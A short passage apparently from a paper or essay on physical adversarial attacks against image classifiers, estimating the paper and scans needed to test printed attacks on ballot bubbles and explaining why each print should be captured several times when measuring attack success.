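For ballot bubbles, this wouldn't take much paper. Attacking 200 bubbles under three norms, with four budgets each, gives 2,400 images. Adding the 200 unattacked originals makes 2,600, which fit on 28 sheets at 96 per sheet. Scanning every sheet five times takes 140 scans. Optimising the attacks would probably take longer than printing them.

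An evaluation needs to capture each print several times, because the average success rate doesn't show whether the same prints succeed each time. Suppose 20% of all captures fool the classifier. If the same 20% of prints succeed every time, the other 80% never succeed, however often a camera records them. If every print has an independent 20% chance at each capture, it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten captures. The difference matters more for a road sign, which a car's camera records many times as it approaches, than for a ballot bubble, which a scanner may read only once.
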